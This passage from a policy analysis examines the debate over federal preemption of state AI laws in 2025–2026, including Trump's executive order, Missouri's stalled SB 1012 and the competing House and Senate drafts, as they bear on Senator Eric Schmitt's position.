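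Both sides also appeal to the history of internet law. Richards said that state regulation had been the main driver of sensible technology rules for three decades. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, draws the opposite lesson, that a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." Laws requiring companies to tell people about stolen data offer evidence for both views. California's took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one, although Congress had never passed a general version. People got this protection because the states didn't wait for Congress, but a company that loses customer records from all fifty states has to check fifty sets of definitions and deadlines.

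Hawley and Rounds don't oppose a national rule in principle. Rounds wanted state laws to stand at least until a national standard was in place. Hawley told Fox News that he agreed with people who said Congress should create one standard, and Marsha Blackburn had taken a similar position in the moratorium fight. They may therefore disagree with Schmitt less than it seems. They want to see the federal rule before giving up the state rules, and Schmitt hasn't said publicly whether he wants that too.

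Schmitt's argument, as he gave it, supports having no AI rules as well as it supports a single national standard. A moratorium would end any clash between Kansas and Missouri, and it would cut the chatbot company's costs more than almost any federal standard would. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that the 2025 proposal would have virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing." Supporters of preemption can reply that generally applicable laws would have survived, so an employee whom the chatbot misled about her insurance might still have a claim. But she could bring it only after the harm, and a state could no longer enforce a targeted rule meant to prevent it. Anyone who thinks AI needs its own rules therefore still has reason to object to a moratorium.

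It has less force against a federal standard that imposes real duties. Riki Parikh, policy director of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, accepted that such a standard "is better than a 50-state patchwork" but found that the White House's March 2026 framework did too little to hold companies accountable, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September 2026 would go further, with both a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. Congress could also stop short of full preemption. Hung (2026), in a Georgetown law journal, discusses federal baselines, waivers for individual states and incentives for states to adopt model laws. A baseline would guarantee Kansans and Missourians minimum protection, but the chatbot company would still face two rules if Missouri went beyond it. A model law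 adopted by both states would remove more of the difference and leave each legislature free to change its law later.

Schmitt doesn't appear to have chosen among these options. Web and news searches found no statement by him after October 2025 on preemption or AI safety rules, though they could easily have missed a local interview or a social media post. Wilmore wrote that Schmitt agreed "consistent federal oversight is key," which sounds more like a standard than a moratorium, but the phrase is Wilmore's. Schmitt came closest to naming what a federal rule might require when he asked Kratsios about disclosure and audits a month before the roundtable.

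## The executive order of December 2025, its effect in Missouri, and the federal bills of 2026

Republican leaders next tried to pause state AI laws through the annual defense policy bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it nearly every year. They and the White House pushed late for the pause, but the compromise text that the House passed in December 2025 did not include it, according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws*. On December 11, the same week, President Trump signed an executive order directed at state AI laws, with Ted Cruz and Howard Lutnick beside him in the Oval Office.

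Schmitt sits on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the defense bill, but there is no known statement by him on the preemption attempt, the executive order, the Missouri bill affected by the order or the federal proposals of 2026. He may have cosponsored a bill without news coverage.

### What Trump ordered

Trump's reasons in the order resemble those Schmitt gave in Kansas City two months earlier. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) states that fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups," and that the United States is in a race with adversaries. Trump also complained of ideological bias in AI models, as Schmitt has. His only example of a bad state law was Colorado's AI Act, which he said might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently.

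Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose their BEAD broadband money for anything other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Trump also told other agencies to review their discretionary grants. Where the law allowed, they could make a grant conditional on the state not passing a conflicting AI law, or promising not to enforce one while the grant lasted. This part of the order reaches further than the moratorium, whose sponsors had tied only broadband money to state AI laws.

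The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful answers. The FCC's deadline runs from the day Commerce publishes its list, so a late list pushes that deadline back.

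Finally, Trump told two advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft legislation for Congress. He told them not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on a state government's own use of AI, or on data centers, apart from general permitting reforms. These exceptions limit only the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and Commerce could still list one. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, a newsletter on state legislation, overstates the exception by treating child safety as exempt from the order's whole approach to preemption. MultiState also found that bills protecting children from chatbots were advancing in the states while broader ones stalled.

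### Why the order does not preempt state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, the laws Congress makes under it, and treaties. An executive order is an instruction to the president's officials, and it can override state law only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president power to make that rule. If California requires an AI company to publish a safety plan and Trump calls the requirement onerous, the company still has to publish the plan. In Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025), Brianna Titone, a sponsor of Colorado's act, called the order "a bunch of hot air" unless Congress passed a preemption law.

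The order therefore depends on other sources of law. An FCC regulation can preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress gave the agency, which mostly covers communications. It is far from clear that this authority extends to AI models. The FTC's policy statement would only give the agency's reading of an existing statute. To use it against Colorado, a company would have to persuade a court that avoiding discrimination requires a model to deceive people. The funding threat is similarly limited because Congress controls federal spending and agencies may add only conditions that a statute permits.

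Sacks has suggested that the federal government can override state AI laws under its authority over interstate commerce. Without a statute from Congress, the task force would have to show that a state law violates the Constitution's implied limits on state regulation of commerce, which is hard after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The Court let California restrict the sale of pork even though the rule affected farmers in other states, as The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) notes. Before Trump signed the order, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that the best-known state AI laws would probably survive such a challenge. A law that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones would be much more vulnerable.

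The administration's first court action relied on a different argument. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's act, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The department argued that the act violates the Equal Protection Clause by pushing developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). If a court accepted that argument, it would strike down Colorado's act on constitutional grounds, but the ruling would do little against a state law that only required safety reports.

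A magistrate judge then shielded companies from penalties under the act until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might amend or replace the act. The pause therefore does not indicate how the court would rule on the act. Weiser had said that Colorado planned to challenge Trump's order.

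By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But federal pressure changed what some legislatures were willing to pass. A Tennessee senator removed the rules for advanced models from his bill, and MultiState also reported stalled or amended bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah.

### Missouri's liability bill

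Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator from Grain Valley, filed Missouri's SB 1012 ten days before Trump signed the order. He wanted a person or a company to answer for any harm an AI system caused. An early version, *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, made the owner or user responsible and allowed claims against developers for defective design. Under that version, a clinic whose AI scheduler lost an urgent referral couldn't blame the software, and the patient might also be able to sue the developer.

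That version also required owners and operators to document their oversight of risky systems and to report serious incidents to the state attorney general. It barred AI systems from marrying, owning property or running a company. It also required a disclaimer on political advertisements with certain AI-made content and made sharing a deepfake of a person a felony.

The bill reached the Senate floor on March 30, 2026, and the debate soon turned to broadband. Jamie Burger, a Republican from Benton in the rural southeast, read Trump's entire order aloud. According to the Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds*, Missouri had won $1.7 billion from BEAD and its approved plan for building networks cost $814 million, so the order put about $900 million at risk. Jason Bean, another rural Republican, said the bill wasn't worth risking that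 money. The Senate set the bill aside that day.

Nicola answered that "an executive order is not law." He was right that the order couldn't void his bill, but the senators feared losing money, which could happen without preemption. They also had to guess at the terms, because the federal government had postponed its guidance on how states could spend the leftover funds. Nicola pointed out that Texas had passed AI protections without losing anything, but that was weak reassurance while the terms were unsettled. Missouri could also lose the money even if it dropped his bill, because Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, had filed a bill in the US Senate to return all $21 billion of the states' leftover funds to the Treasury.

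The White House was also involved. Mitchell (2026), in *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*, reported for the conservative Daily Signal that the White House had called lawmakers in Missouri and Tennessee. In the same article, however, Nicola said he had called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, who told him the bill was overly broad and some of its penalties "a bit steep." The bill's early text partly supports Meyer's criticism, since its deepfake crime had no exception for consent or satire. Mitchell also put the broadband money at almost $90 million, about a tenth of what the state's own figures imply.

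Nicola agreed to soften the bill for developers. The version the Senate took up at the end of April created no new civil liability outside its chatbot rules, and federal law would prevail wherever the two conflicted, according to the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026). Senators removed the proposed deepfake crime, which Nicola had wanted to keep. Burger added a line barring AI systems from identifying as male or female.

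The chatbot rules were still substantial. Companies offering companion chatbots would have had to keep a protocol for users who mention suicide, remind users every two hours that they were talking to a machine, and report crisis conversations to the state each year. An injured user could have sued for at least $1,000 per violation.

The Senate passed this version 20–10 on May 6. FastDemocracy's bill history, *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*, shows that the House Emerging Issues Committee voted it down on May 12, and the Columbia Missourian reported that the vote was unanimous. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, told the committee that the bill was too broad, and the state chamber of commerce complained of drafting errors. Nicola blamed large technology companies' lobbyists, according to KXCV's *Missouri lawmakers likely will try property tax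 reform again* (2026).

The broadband threat clearly delayed the bill and probably helped weaken it. There is less evidence that it killed the bill, because the Senate passed it despite the threat and the reported testimony in the House was about other faults. House members did know about the money, though. Louis Riggs, a Republican representative from Hannibal, had said that restricting AI would "literally cost us $900 million."

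Nicola and Burger, who were on opposite sides in March, both wanted Congress to act. Nicola told KXCV that fifty different state laws would be "very cumbersome" for companies like Google and Meta, and that whether he refiled his bill would depend on Washington. Burger, who lives 20 miles from Illinois, asked how Missouri could regulate people who "go across state lines." His worry that a state law would be too easy to escape differed from Schmitt's objection that two states' laws would be too hard to follow. A federal law could address both problems if it contained rules and someone enforced them.

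### The federal proposals

The administration released its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. A bipartisan House draft followed in June, and by September three senators were negotiating another.

| Proposal | What it would preempt | For how long | What it would put in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | At least state regulation of how companies develop models; generally applicable laws would survive | No fixed term reported | National policies on children, censorship, intellectual property and communities |
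| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | State laws aimed at AI model development; rules on deploying and using AI would survive | Three years | Audits of leading AI companies twice a year, and a legal basis for existing federal AI programs |
| Senate draft, reported in September | State AI laws, with the exact scope unpublished | No fixed term reported | A duty of care for the most advanced developers, and federal power to block unsafe models |

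Jay Obernolte, who had championed the moratorium, wrote the 269-page House draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies facing audits. The headline overstates the preemption, which would leave many consumer protections in place.

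Even so, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group had a different objection, that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The Senate negotiators were Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan reported, citing Reuters, that their duty of care would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Cruz described those risks as biological or nuclear threats. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September 14, the senators had not published any text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

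Marsha Blackburn, who had her own draft, and Josh Hawley also mattered to the outcome. Someone involved in the Tennessee legislation told Mitchell that the two senators were "pretty far off" from the weaker standards in the House, and that pressing legislators in their home states had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation." Hawley was also pushing for a vote on a separate AI bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

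Trump was another obstacle. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune said guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me," but that Trump saw no role for Congress. Trump's position is odd because his own order promised to work with Congress on a national standard. It would also leave him with tools that cannot preempt state law by themselves.

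Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the Senate bill the most likely to lead to action that year. By September 28, however, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass nothing on AI before the November elections except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs. By October 9, Maria Cantwell had also offered a framework for advanced models. That day, Londono argued that any federal framework would do little good unless it preempted state law. No report of a vote on any of these proposals has appeared since. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire with the current session.

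### How the proposals fit Schmitt's reasons

Judging from Schmitt's earlier remarks, the White House framework looks like the easiest for him to support. It offers a national policy with few burdens on companies, and its aim of preventing censorship matches a concern he has raised at nearly every opportunity. The executive order has the same aims but wouldn't solve the problem he described in Kansas City. If Kansas and Missouri had different AI rules, both would stay in force until a court struck one down or a state gave in to keep its funding.

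The Obernolte–Trahan draft fits Schmitt's concern for small companies, because its audits apply to a few of the largest developers. He had also asked Kratsios about audit standards. But the draft would do less for his example of neighboring states, because it would leave in place state rules about how customers use AI products. A Kansas City company that builds a product on someone else's model might still face different rules of this kind in Kansas and Missouri.

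The Senate draft would be the hardest for Schmitt to decide on. It would also exempt small companies from its duties and override state laws. But it would give the federal government the power to block a model, which resembles the long European pre-release process that Sam Altman had criticized to him. Schmitt sued the federal government over online censorship, so he might also fear how a future administration would use that power. Limiting it to biological and nuclear risks and allowing appeals to a court could ease that fear. His view of the race with China could lead him to support or oppose the draft, depending on whether he thought releasing a dangerous model was a greater risk than delaying it.

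The bill's effect also depends on how many state laws it overrides. If it displaced all state AI laws but regulated only catastrophic risks, Missouri couldn't enforce a suicide protocol for chatbots, and no federal rule would replace it. That would be close to a permanent moratorium on that subject. A senator who wanted federal rules in place of the state rules would need a narrower override or a longer list of federal duties.

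Schmitt could have to choose sooner than most senators because he sits on the Commerce Committee. Cruz canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, but said in September that the committee might still take it up. Schmitt could then offer amendments on both the override and the power to block models.
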